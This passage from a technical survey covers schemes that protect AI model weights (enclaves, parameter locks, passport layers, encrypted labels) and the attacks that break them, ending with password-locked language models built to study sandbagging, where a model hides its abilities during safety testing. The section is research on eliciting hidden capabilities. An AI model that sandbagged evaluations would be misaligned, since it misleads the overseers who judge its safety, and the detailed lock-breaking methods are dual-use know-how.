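The team tried the attack on BERT, two small Qwen models and an image model. The table gives the average accuracy of the stolen copies over ten combinations of model and task. The copies averaged 91.11% when the model was unprotected and 62.51% when the attacker had black-box access.

| Scheme | Disguised weights used as they are | After the attack |
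|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |

The middle column helps explain why these schemes looked secure. Disguised weights are a worse starting point than the public model, so an attacker who trains directly from them gets a poor copy. Once the attacker has undone the disguise, the copy is almost as good as one made from an unprotected model.

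The attack requires the public model that the owner started from, so it would not work against a company that trained its model from scratch and published no earlier version. Zhou and colleagues also tested only how each scheme transforms the weights and did not rebuild TransLinkGuard's full exchange with the enclave. This omission matters little for the conclusion, because the user can read the shuffled weights on the GPU however well the masks protect the exchange.

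Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns. Against their own attack, it reduced the average accuracy of the copies to about the black-box level, with roughly the same overhead as ArrowCloak. They did not adapt the attack to the new disguise and do not claim that it is secure in general, a caution that seems right given what happened to ArrowCloak. Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that the existing schemes that run quickly are insecure, while those with security guarantees are slow because the GPU and the enclave must communicate so often.

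### Whom everyone has to trust

Keeping the whole model inside an enclave avoids the problem of disguised weights, but the protection then depends entirely on the hardware. Li et al. and Zhou et al. both assume that the enclave is sound and exclude attacks that extract its secrets indirectly, for example by observing its timing or memory use.

In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access can defeat current enclaves. They attached inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a report that makes an ordinary program look like an approved one in a real enclave, and a broker that accepts the report will send the program the master key. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the products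 to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

This answer is more reassuring to owners whose customers run the model on a rented cloud server. Those customers never touch the machine, though the owner has to trust the cloud company to keep others away from it. A customer who keeps the server in their own building has exactly the access that these attacks need, and the customers who most want this arrangement include hospitals with confidential records. The owner then has to rely on the customer's honesty or the difficulty of the attack, as well as on the chip maker's design and protection of its keys.

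The enclave that hides the weights from the hospital also hides what the owner's program does with the hospital's records. The hospital can block all the program's network connections except the one to the key broker, and can ask an independent expert to inspect the code that matches the approved hash. The hospital still depends on the broker for a key whenever the program restarts. If the owner goes out of business or withdraws the licence, the hospital will have an encrypted file it cannot use.

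## Models locked by altering their parameters

A model with a parameter lock loads and runs normally, but its answers are useless until a key corrects the weights. The owner can usually apply the lock to a finished model without any training. But an attacker doesn't need to recover the exact original weights, because neural networks tolerate small errors in them and further training can correct large ones.

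### Encrypting every weight

*Deep-Lock* (Alam and Mukhopadhyay, 2020) described an early lock of this kind. It assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure, can read every locked weight, has some labelled data and lacks only the key. Cryptographers make the same assumption when they judge a cipher.

Deep-Lock expands a master key into a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. It writes the weight in binary and computes the locked weight

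wᵢ′ = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ].

Here ⊕ flips the bits of wᵢ wherever kᵢ has a 1, and S is a fixed public table that replaces each pattern of bits with another. Unlocking reverses the two steps: wᵢ = S⁻¹[wᵢ′] ⊕ kᵢ. The user supplies the master key with every query, so no unlocked copy should remain in memory between queries, unlike with whole-file encryption. Someone who controls the machine and has the key could presumably still copy the weights during a query.

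The team tested three small image networks, the largest with about 1.25 million weights. The right key restored the original accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, the average accuracy was no better than guessing.

Deep-Lock takes its substitution table and key expansion from AES, the standard cipher. AES repeats its substitution and mixing steps at least ten times, but Deep-Lock makes only one pass over each weight, so anyone who knows a weight's original value can calculate its key as kᵢ = S⁻¹[wᵢ′] ⊕ wᵢ. AES's key expansion can also be run backwards, so a few of these keys might reveal the rest. An owner who fine-tunes a public model and leaves some of its weights unchanged would give attackers the original values they need.

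### Withholding the largest weights

Later schemes alter only a small part of the model. ADALOC, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, propose, removes the neurons with the largest weights and uses the missing numbers as the key:

1. For each neuron in a layer, add up the absolute values of its weights. This sum is the neuron's ℓ1 norm. In image networks, the same calculation applies to filters, small grids of weights that detect patterns.
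2. Rank the layer's neurons by this sum and select the top 5%.
3. Record the position and value of each selected weight, including the weights that connect these neurons to the next layer.
4. Set all of these weights to zero.

If S is the set of selected positions and θᵢ is the original weight at position i, the key is the list

κ = {(i, θᵢ) : i ∈ S}.

An authorised user unlocks the model by writing each value back at its position. Selecting the weights requires no training data because the method uses a weight's size as a sign of how sensitive the model is to losing it. Engineers who shrink networks often use the same measure to decide which weights to keep.

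A small example is a network that adds the outputs of three neurons and approves a loan if the total is above 5. Each neuron has two weights, and the applicant's data are the numbers 2 and 1.

| Neuron | Weights | Sum of absolute values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −3 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C | −0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The owner removes neuron A because it has the largest weights. The distributed file contains the weights (0, 0, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 1), and the key, {(1, 4), (2, −3)}, lists the positions and values of the removed weights. With the key, the total is 7.5 and the network approves the loan, but without it the total is 2.5 and the network refuses.

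If the owner updates the model on new data, ADALOC allows only the weights in the key to change. Training might change the first two weights to 3 and 1, which makes this applicant's total 9.5. When the owner locks the model again by setting those two weights to zero, it becomes (0, 0, 1, 0.5, −0.5, 1), the same file that customers already have. The owner sends them the new key {(1, 3), (2, 1)}, and someone who has only the file gains nothing from the update.

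Ordinary fine-tuning could have changed all six weights. If neuron B's weights had become 2 and 1.5, it would have contributed 5.5 by itself, and the network would have approved the loan without the key. ADALOC addresses this problem, where an update can accidentally undo a lock.

### What the proof and the tests establish

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance of the network's outputs, which they present as a guarantee that the model is unusable without the key. Removing a fraction α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies the main term of this limit by at most (1 − α)^L, which is 0.54 for 5% of the weights and 12 layers. This result is weaker than the guarantee, because variance can fall a lot without reducing accuracy. Halving every score, for example, leaves the same label with the highest score. The theorem also treats weights as independent random numbers, which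 trained weights are not. The evidence that the lock works therefore comes from the experiments.

In one of these, the team created the key for ResNet-152, a large image network, on a dataset of handwritten digits and then adapted the model to other datasets. The last column of the table shows the best result an attacker achieved by fine-tuning the locked model on up to 20% of the new data.

| Dataset | With the key | Without the key | After the attack |
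|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 labels) | 92.60% | 10.01% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 88.88% | 1.02% | 6.1% |

Without the key, the model performs no better than guessing. Authorised users lose little accuracy on these datasets compared with full fine-tuning, which gave 93.07%, 94.27% and 87.35%. Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. When the team trained a random 5% of neurons instead of the largest, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 28.57%.

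The lock also worked on language models that sort text into categories. BERT's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3% without the key. But updating only the key lowered scores more on some language tasks. On a dataset of tweets, the model DeBERTa scored 66.20%, compared with 74.50% after full fine-tuning. The team did not test models that generate text.

The zeros in the file show which positions belong to the key, so only the values are secret. Wang and colleagues suggest storing these values in an enclave. By contrast, *NNSplitter* (2023) keeps its altered weights within the normal range so that attackers cannot easily find them.

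An ADALOC key is static and large. For a model with 32 billion weights, 5% is 1.6 billion numbers, or about 3.2 GB at two bytes each. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects to the burden of distributing extra weights securely and proposes a key that rearranges weights trained for that purpose. Anyone with a leaked ADALOC key can also remove the lock completely by writing the values back, which leaves them with an ordinary model that they can copy.

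### Withholding a pattern or hiding an order

LoREnc withholds part of the value of every weight in a matrix instead of deleting a few weights entirely. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest. Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, as in a multiplication table. A matrix made of only a few such patterns is called low-rank and takes up little space. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, storing four patterns takes 32,768 numbers, while storing every weight takes 16.8 million.

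Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, write the original matrix as W = W̃ + L, where L contains the four largest patterns. The owner distributes only W̃. Authorised users also receive a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank matrix A that adapts the model to a particular task. LoREnc adds L to the adapter and splits the sum into a key K, which holds the largest patterns, and a remainder E, which looks like an ordinary adapter. Secure hardware stores K, and the running model combines the parts:

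W̃ + E + K = W + A.

With the key, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave almost exactly its original output, and the calculation took 0.22% longer on a phone. Without the key, its average CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118, and the language model GPT-2 only repeated a quotation mark and the word "a". Withholding four patterns was not enough for the compact image generator Sana, however, which still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes until the team withheld 16.

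Ahn and colleagues also tested Spectral DeTuning, an attack that reconstructs an original model from several fine-tuned versions of it. The attack failed against the protected files. But a customer who could read the keys for several tasks would have several complete fine-tuned models, which the attack was designed to use. The team assume that secure hardware prevents customers from reading the keys, and they claim practical resistance to such attacks, not cryptographic security.

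*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the key in the accelerator, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. As in TransLinkGuard, the owner shuffles the weights, but only in one layer, and a small circuit in the chip, instead of an enclave, rearranges the data to match. A customer who buys the chip in effect buys a licence. With 7,168 key bits, the method added less than 0.1% to the computation.

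Shuffling a few randomly chosen neurons would hardly affect a large language model. LLA therefore selects neurons that produce outliers, unusually large values on which the model depends heavily. But an attacker could then find the few most important neurons and try different orders for those alone. To prevent this, LLA first applies a fixed rotation, which mixes the selected values so that they all matter about equally.

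Li and colleagues tested attackers who could query a working copy of the model and had two hours for each attempt to recover the key. The best attack returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original places when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. A lock that flipped the signs of values instead of shuffling them was weaker, and the attack recovered every key bit for one model.

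Two hours on a workstation is little computing time for an attempt to steal a valuable model. Zhou and colleagues broke TransLinkGuard by comparing the protected model's weights with those of a public version, whereas these attacks used the model's outputs. If the owner had started from a public model, that comparison would probably work here too, because the rotation is not secret. Every chip that runs the same file needs the same key, so someone who extracts the key from one chip can unlock every copy of that file.

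### Where the cryptographic proof stops

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme for companies that install their models on customers' devices. KeyObf combines standard cryptography with a parameter lock, which makes it fairly easy to see what each part protects.

The lock multiplies the weights of some layers by a number α, so later layers must multiply by 1/α to correct the result. KeyObf splits this correction into two factors, one in the model and one in the key:

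1/α = r_emb × r_key.

For example, if α is 0.2, the correction is 5. With a key factor of 20, the factor in the model is 0.25, so a user without the key factor gets values 20 times too small at that point.

The owner derives the key factors with HMAC-SHA256, which turns a secret key and a message into a number that nobody can predict without the key. The owner uses the same function to derive a personal key for each customer, and encrypts the list of factors for each customer with AES-256-GCM, which also detects any change to the encrypted data. If these standard methods are secure, customers cannot calculate each other's keys, and outsiders cannot read or forge a credential.

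The proof covers the credential but not the factors it contains. Song and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls the device may bypass the credential check. The attacker could then ignore the credential and search for factors that make the model work.

The model can work without the exact factors. In one test with the image network ResNet-56, the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy when all its factors were up to 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high. Each factor lies between 10 and 50, so if the whole model used a single factor, about 20 well-spaced guesses would cover the range, even though HMAC-SHA256 supplies the factor with 53 bits of precision. The team's own search found a single factor within 53 tries in all three trials. With ten factors, a search of up to 2,000 tries with 100 labelled images also succeeded every time. With 44 factors, the same search failed in all three trials,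 although the average accuracy still reached 52.6%. With 352 factors, one for each channel (a separate output of a layer), accuracy stayed at 1.9%.

Song and colleagues therefore recommend many factors, but the 352 factors are not independent. All channels at the same point in the network share the same α, so each channel's embedded factor and key factor multiply to the same number. If two channels have embedded factors of 0.25 and 0.125, the second key factor must be twice the first. An attacker who can read the embedded factors has only one unknown to find at each point. The test model had ten such points, which would reduce the search to ten unknowns. The search in the paper did not use this relationship, but it succeeded every time when there were ten unknowns.

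KeyObf hides the weights in the program's code and disguises the model's structure to keep attackers from reading the embedded factors. But a tool that monitors the running program still extracted 48.9% of the weights, with or without the key mechanism, and no cryptographic assumption protects the rest. All customers receive the same factors, so if one customer extracts and publishes them, the owner cannot restore protection by issuing new credentials for the same model.

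### Repairing the model instead of finding the key

Fine-tuning defeated several earlier locks. HPNN trains a network so that secret bits in the hardware control the signs of some of its internal values. Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite an attack that used 10% of the training data to restore HPNN models to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) tests locks that make a model fail on unapproved hardware. At one setting, retraining recovered most of the accuracy in about five passes through the data. *PrivDNN* (2026), which encrypts selected neurons, reports that tuning on 1,000 examples almost always improved the broken model, though not to the accuracy that authorised users get.

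Ahn and colleagues compared LoREnc with NNSplitter by fine-tuning locked versions of Stable Diffusion. The table gives the CLIP scores after one pass through the attacker's data. The original model scored 0.267.

| Training examples | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

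Training on 1,000 examples removed NNSplitter's lock. The lock had changed only 2,295 of the model's hundreds of millions of weights, so there was little to repair. LoREnc's lock lasted much longer, but training on 100,000 examples still recovered about three quarters of the lost score, and more training might have recovered more. Withholding 64 patterns instead of four held the score to 0.187 after the same attack, but made the calculation 28% slower on a phone.

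Deep-Lock appeared to do better, because fine-tuning its locked models on 10% of the training data left them no more accurate than guessing. But an attacker with that much data could discard the locked weights and train a new network, which would normally do much better than guessing. The result shows only that the encrypted weights, like TransLinkGuard's shuffled ones, are a poor starting point for training, perhaps because scrambling their bits produces some extremely large values.

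The same applies to ADALOC's figure of 26.6% on CIFAR-10. A fifth of that dataset is 10,000 images, and an attacker could almost certainly get a better model by using them to fine-tune the public version of ResNet-152 that the researchers started from. The tests should therefore measure how much the locked file helps an attacker who already has the data and any public models.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with earlier locks also favours ADALOC more than it appears to. After adapting to new datasets, models locked with NNSplitter and two other methods reached between 76% and 93% accuracy without the key. Training could change the weights outside the key in those models, while ADALOC's update changed only the key, which the owner then removed. An attacker is not bound by the owner's restriction and can train every weight, but the paper does not test this attack on an ADALOC model with the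 whole dataset.

Wang and colleagues also leave out attackers who exploit knowledge of how ADALOC chose the key positions, which they list as a limitation. The method is public, and the zeros reveal those positions. Such an attacker could fill them with small random numbers and train only those positions at first, much as the owner does in an update. This may work better than ordinary fine-tuning, because in a simple network gradient descent cannot restore a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The risk is greatest for an owner who trained the original model privately, since most of its weights are still in the file.

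There is less evidence about the other two schemes. Song and colleagues report no fine-tuning attack on KeyObf. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning an LLA model with the wrong key could cost more than training a new model, but they did not test this. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might use distillation to replace the whole protected block. Because LLA puts all its key bits in that one block, the attacker could keep the rest of the model unchanged.

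## Image classifiers trained around a secret

An owner can apply a parameter lock to a model that already works, or choose a secret before training and train the network to depend on it. Researchers tried the second approach on image classifiers several years before they tried it on language models, and much of the early work on counterfeit credentials concerns these classifiers. The secret can change the input images, the calculations in the middle layers or the output labels.

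### Shuffling the picture

Mu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EncryIP*, mention a 2020 design by Maung and Kiya that uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels of every picture. In its simplest form, such a scheme works like this:

1. The owner divides each training picture into small square blocks.
2. The key determines an order, and the owner rearranges the values in every block accordingly. With the order (3, 1, 4, 2), a block with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes 30, 10, 40, 20.
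3. The owner trains the network on the shuffled pictures, with their true labels.
4. An authorised user shuffles each new picture in the same way before the network classifies it.

Someone without the key can only submit ordinary or wrongly shuffled pictures. The network was not trained on pictures like these, so it should often misclassify them.

Xue and colleagues describe two related schemes. Chen and Wu give authorised users a conversion module that makes calculated changes to the pixels. AprilPyone and Kiya apply the keyed transformation to feature maps, the intermediate results that a network computes from a picture.

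A block of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours contains 48 values, which can be arranged in about 10^61 orders, far too many to try them all. But an attacker may be able to work out the order gradually. A partly correct order probably makes the picture partly recognisable, so the attacker could check whether a guess was getting closer by measuring the network's accuracy on a few labelled pictures. The attacker could also fine-tune the network on ordinary pictures.

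The shuffling order is a static key that is easy to copy. If every block uses the same order, someone who sees a single picture before and after shuffling can usually work out the order by comparing the blocks. They can then add the shuffling step to the front of the network and distribute the combined model, which anyone can use with ordinary pictures.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, put the secret in the middle of the network. Image classifiers slide filters across a picture, an operation called convolution, and each filter produces one channel of results. The network usually then multiplies each channel by a scale factor γ and adds a shift β. Both are normally learned numbers stored in the model file. A passport layer calculates them from a secret instead:

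output = γX + β, where X = W ∗ X_c,

γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β).

Here X_c is the data entering the layer, W is its weights and ∗ is convolution. P_γ and P_β are the two parts of the passport, each the same size as the layer's input, and Avg averages over all positions. The same weights therefore process both the picture and the passport. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues made the passports by running chosen images through another trained network and keeping its intermediate results.

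A small example uses a single channel and replaces the convolution with a weighted sum of two numbers, with weights (2, −1). The input (3, 1) gives X = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The passport has two positions, and its second part gives β = −1. The table shows the results for a right and a wrong first part.

| Passport for the scale | Weighted sums | γ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: (1, 1) and (2, 1) | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 |
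| Wrong: (0, 1) and (1, 4) | −1 and −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 × 5 − 1 = −8.5 |

Many networks replace negative values with zero before the next layer, so the wrong passport deletes a feature that should have been strong and does similar damage in other channels.

The signs of the scale factors also carry a message. During training, Fan and colleagues add the penalty

Σ max(0.1 − γᵢbᵢ, 0),

where bᵢ is 1 or −1, the sign that the owner has chosen for channel i. The penalty disappears only when every factor has the chosen sign and a size of at least 0.1. Eight signs encode one character, so a layer with 256 channels can hold 32 characters. The team embedded the text "this is an example signature" in AlexNet, an early image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.89% with the right signature, compared with 91.12% for an unprotected network. A partly wrong signature gave 82.83%, and a completely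 wrong one gave 11.44%, close to random guessing.

Fan and colleagues designed passports mainly to prove who owns a model. Only one of their three versions requires users to supply a passport. In the other two, the released model runs without one, and the owner keeps the passport as evidence in case of a dispute.

### Counterfeit passports

In an **ambiguity attack**, someone casts doubt on who owns a model by constructing a second credential that appears to show that they own it. The attacks on passports come from research on ambiguity attacks, but they also matter for access control, because anyone with a working counterfeit passport can use the model.

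Fan and colleagues tested two kinds of counterfeit. Random passports gave an accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who had the entire training set and searched for scale and shift values, with the other weights fixed, reached at most 84% with AlexNet and 70% with ResNet-18. The team counted both attempts as failures because a counterfeit had to come within 3 percentage points of the genuine accuracy for AlexNet, or 20 points for ResNet-18, to cast doubt on ownership. A thief who only wants a working classifier might be satisfied with 84%, though the rule may be sensible for a court.

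Chen, Tian and colleagues got much better results with far less data in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023). Their attacker has the model's weights and some labelled pictures but no passport. The attack leaves the released weights unchanged and trains small extra networks to supply the missing scale factors and shifts. The table compares the model's accuracy under counterfeit and genuine passports.

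| Network and dataset | Share of training data | Genuine | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, 5 passport layers | 10% | 88.88% | 88.20% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 18 passport layers | 10% | 94.81% | 92.11% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 90.20% | 84.22% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2% | 75.05% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-18, Caltech-256, 10 passport layers | 10% | 55.43% | 47.85% |

For both CIFAR datasets, 2% of the training data is 1,000 pictures. A network trained from scratch on so few would normally score much lower, so most of the counterfeit's accuracy must come from the stolen weights. The attack was less successful on Caltech-256, which has 256 kinds of object and fewer pictures of each.

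The attacker doesn't need any of the owner's training pictures. In another test, ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the attacker had the other 10,000. The model reached 92.17% accuracy with the attacker's counterfeit passport, compared with 93.12% with the genuine one. When the attacker had only 2,000 of those pictures, it still reached 85.67%.

### Why a learned check accepts counterfeits

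The small example above has more than one working passport. If the passport's first part is (2, 2) and (3, 4), both weighted sums are 2, so γ is again 2 and the output is again 9. A real passport can vary in far more ways. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the part that sets the scale contains 256 × 8 × 8 = 16,384 numbers. The layer reduces these to 256 factors using only multiplication and addition, so infinitely many passports give exactly the same factors.

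The counterfeit's scale factors don't have to match the owner's either. In AlexNet with five passport layers, about 80% of their signs differed. Chen and colleagues also took a ResNet-18 with a single passport layer, started its 64 scale factors from different combinations of signs and retrained it on the full dataset. The accuracy stayed close to the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched. A learned layer has no separate rule for deciding whether a passport is valid, so any values that give the next layer useful features will work.

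An attacker can also find such values gradually, because the model's accuracy indicates how close an attempt is. In Fan and colleagues' test, accuracy was 82.83% with the partly wrong signature and 11.44% with the completely wrong one. Training uses such feedback to improve the values step by step. A digital signature verifier provides no such feedback, because it rejects a signature with one wrong bit just as it rejects a random one. Valid signatures may be numerous too, but nobody knows a practical way to find one without the secret key.

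Counterfeiting a passport also removes the lock, because the scale and shift don't depend on the input image. Once someone has calculated them, they can store them in the file as ordinary numbers and discard the passport. Chen and colleagues' attack produces such a network, which anyone can run without a credential. An authorised user could do the same with a genuine passport, in a few moments and with no loss of accuracy. A passport layer is close to a parameter lock in this respect, since the released file lacks certain values and the credential supplies them.

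### How the defenders responded

Chen and colleagues suggest two possible remedies but tested neither. One is to place the passport layers at positions that depend on a secret key. This would make the missing values harder to locate, but probably only if the file gave no other sign of where they belonged. The other is to hide the owner's mark in the network's intermediate results instead of its weights.

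Other researchers tied passports to a cryptographic hash. In trapdoor normalisation, a scheme described by Xu, Cui and Chang in *CHIP* (2025), the signs of the scale factors must match a hash of the passport. An attacker may find another passport that makes the network accurate, but its hash will almost certainly not match the signs. According to *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), researchers added the hash in response to the argument that making accuracy depend on the passport is not enough to stop forgery.

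The hash helps in a dispute, when an arbitrator can calculate it. It doesn't restrict use, because the network doesn't calculate the hash when it classifies a picture, so a counterfeit with the wrong hash can still produce the right labels.

Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Steganographic Passport*, combined a hash with a change to the network's activation functions, the simple operations that follow each layer. They intended this change to make the network more sensitive to a forged passport. They then repeated the counterfeit attack with 10% of the training data. Against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, counterfeits for three older schemes scored more than 94%. Against the new design the results varied a lot:

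| Network and dataset | Genuine passport | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.89% | 92.87% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.10% | 50.27% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.38% | 16.11% |

The choice of activation function also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scored 17.76% with counterfeit passports under one function and 91.93% under another, although genuine passports worked about equally well with both. Nobody could have predicted this from a security proof, and a better attack might change the figures again. The attack on the new design also had to use factors consistent with the hash, but someone who only wanted access could ignore that requirement. Cui and colleagues release a version of the model that runs without a passport, so their results concern ownership and tampering more than unauthorised use.

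Xu and colleagues return to access control. They noticed that a network could still work with a slightly wrong passport, because its convolution and averaging steps suppress small differences. They therefore added a direct connection from the passport to the scale and shift, and gave each customer a separate model and passport. In a test with five customers on CIFAR-10, each model was about as accurate as an unprotected one when given its own passport, but less than 21% accurate when given any of the other four.

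This prevents customers from exchanging passports, but the scale and shift are still fixed numbers for each passport. A customer with both the model and the passport can store those numbers as before and pass on a model that needs no credential. The owner might recognise whose copy it was but could not stop people from using it.

For models on a server, Xu and colleagues recommend a simpler arrangement in which the server checks the customer's passport with a hash, then runs the part of the network that doesn't need a passport, because that part is faster. The passport then works as an ordinary check outside the network.

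### Encrypting the labels

EncryIP leaves the pictures and layers unchanged and encrypts the labels. Mu and colleagues wanted to use real cryptography, with a security proof, to control what an unauthorised user can learn from the output. The scheme works as follows:

1. The owner generates a public key and a different secret key for each authorised user.
2. The owner encrypts each label once. The result is a code of three numbers. In the paper's example, label 7 becomes (4, 5, 8).
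3. The owner trains the network to produce these codes instead of the labels. The network has a row of outputs for each of the three numbers, and the positions of its strongest outputs give the code.
4. When someone submits a picture, software around the network changes the code at random in a way that still encrypts the same label.
5. The user decrypts the new code with their secret key.

The encryption uses a cyclic group, a set of q elements in which every element is a power of one starting element, g₁. Let g₂ = g₁ᵗ for a secret number t. If m is the label, r is a random number and (a, b) is a user's secret key, the code is

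(g₁ʳ, g₂ʳ, hʳm), where h = g₁ᵃg₂ᵇ.

The user raises the first number to the power a and the second to the power b, then multiplies the results to get hʳ. Dividing the third number by hʳ gives m. Since h equals g₁ to the power a + bt, every pair (a, b) with the same value of a + bt works as a key, so the owner can give users different keys without retraining the network.

Accuracy hardly changed for authorised users. With ResNet-18, they got 90.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.30% for the ordinary network, and 61.78% on ImageNet, compared with 62.31%. With a wrong key, accuracy was 0.75% on CIFAR-10 and 0.11% on ImageNet.

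The security proof assumes a group so large that nobody can work out the secret powers. In the experiments, however, q was the smallest prime at least as large as the number of labels, which is 11 for CIFAR-10 and 1,009 for ImageNet. For each value of b, exactly one value of a gives a valid key, so someone could choose any b, try every a, and reach a working key in at most q attempts. They could identify it by testing each key on a few labelled pictures.

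A larger group would prevent this, but the network needs one output for every element of the group in each of the three rows, or 3q outputs. A group large enough to be secure has far more elements than a network could have outputs. The owner would have to represent the codes differently, and the network would have to learn that representation accurately.

Two customers who cooperate can forge keys even in a large group. If their keys are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), they can calculate

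t = (a₂ − a₁) / (b₁ − b₂),

with arithmetic modulo q, and then make valid keys for anyone they like. Mu and colleagues state that the scheme assumes customers don't cooperate.

Someone with white-box access can probably bypass the encryption. The network learns one fixed code for each label, and software applies the random change afterwards, in a step the attacker can skip. That leaves a simple substitution code, which the attacker can break by running the network on a few labelled pictures of each kind, noting the most common code for each, and writing a table that converts codes to labels.

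For CIFAR-10, 50 pictures, five for each label, would probably be enough, because the network classifies about nine out of ten pictures correctly. The attack needs no training and no secret key. Together, the table and the network form a standalone model that is essentially as accurate as the one authorised users get, however strong the encryption is. Mu and colleagues do not test this attack, but it follows from the fact that they fix one code for each label.

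They claim that fine-tuning cannot remove the protection, and the models kept their accuracy through five rounds of fine-tuning. But each round used encrypted labels, as an owner would when updating the model, whereas an attacker would use true labels or train a new final layer to convert the codes.

EncryIP therefore avoids the weakness of passport layers, since its keys could be hard to forge in a large enough group. Its encryption may also be useful on a server, where outsiders see only the randomised codes. But once the owner distributes the model, an attacker doesn't need a working key, because the network has already separated the pictures into their correct classes.

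### What the training costs

In Fan and colleagues' tests, the version that requires a passport took 18% longer to train with ResNet-18 and 27% longer with AlexNet. It also classified images about 10% more slowly. The versions that learn to work both with and without a passport took more than twice as long to train as an ordinary network.

Training a model to work in both ways can also reduce its accuracy. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, a two-branch version of the original design scored 62.88% with its passport on CIFAR-100, while an unprotected ResNet-18 scored 76.42%. Later designs lost less than two percentage points in the same test.

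Adding customers is a greater problem for a commercial owner. Most earlier passport schemes require the owner to retrain the model for every new passport, which may be acceptable for a small classifier but takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Xu and colleagues reduce this computation by adjusting only the passport and a small part of the network for each customer, which takes 5,000 steps and needs no training data. EncryIP only needs to calculate a new key, but with the 11-element group used for CIFAR-10, it can give different keys to at most 11 customers.

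These results all come from image classifiers that are small by current standards. *SEAL* (2025) applies the passport idea to LoRA adapters for language models with up to seven billion parameters, but uses it to prove ownership rather than to control access. Its tests suggest that a counterfeit passport must be more than 60% similar to the genuine one to pass. *SEAL* describes this as practically impossible without knowing the original, but it is still a much looser requirement than that of a digital signature.

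## Password-locked language models

A language model can learn to depend on a secret without the structural changes that a passport layer requires, because the secret can be a phrase in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, which directly tests how well a trained-in lock resists removal.

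The team built its password-locked models to test whether auditors can draw out capabilities that a model hides, not to protect property. AI companies test new models for dangerous skills, and a model that performs below its real ability on such a test looks safer than it is. Researchers call this underperformance sandbagging. Real cases are hard to study because nobody knows how well the model could have done. With a password-locked model, researchers can use the password to measure the full ability, then see how much of it an auditor recovers without the password. *Password-locked models*, an earlier post from Redwood Research, gives another purpose, to find out how well organisations could hide what their models can do.

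Other researchers use passwords to sell or restrict access to a model. If an auditor can remove the lock, that is bad for the model's owner, because a thief could use the same method.

### Training the lock

The training set combines the answers of two models, a strong one and a weak one:

D_lock = {(x, y) : y ~ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y ~ π_strong(x)}.

Here x is a problem, y is an answer, pwd is the password and the plus signs join pieces of text. The notation y ~ π_weak(x) means that y is an answer the weak model gave to x. Every problem therefore appears both with the password and a strong answer, and without it and a weak answer. For mathematics, the procedure was as follows:

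1. The team fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-1B, on the strong model's answers. It learned to attempt the problems in the right format, but it still got nearly all of them wrong.
2. For each problem, they sampled one answer from each model.
3. They put the password before and after the problem when they paired it with the strong answer. With the weak answer they used no password in 20% of cases and a wrong one in the other 80%.
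4. They fine-tuned a copy of the strong model on both kinds of example for eight passes, with fresh answers each time.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The wrong passwords were mostly unrelated sentences and strings of characters, which trained the model not to respond to just any odd phrase.

The team used four main tasks. One was code critique, in which the model had to explain why a piece of code was wrong. Others included multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and mathematics problems from the MATH collection.

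| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model | Good answers for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
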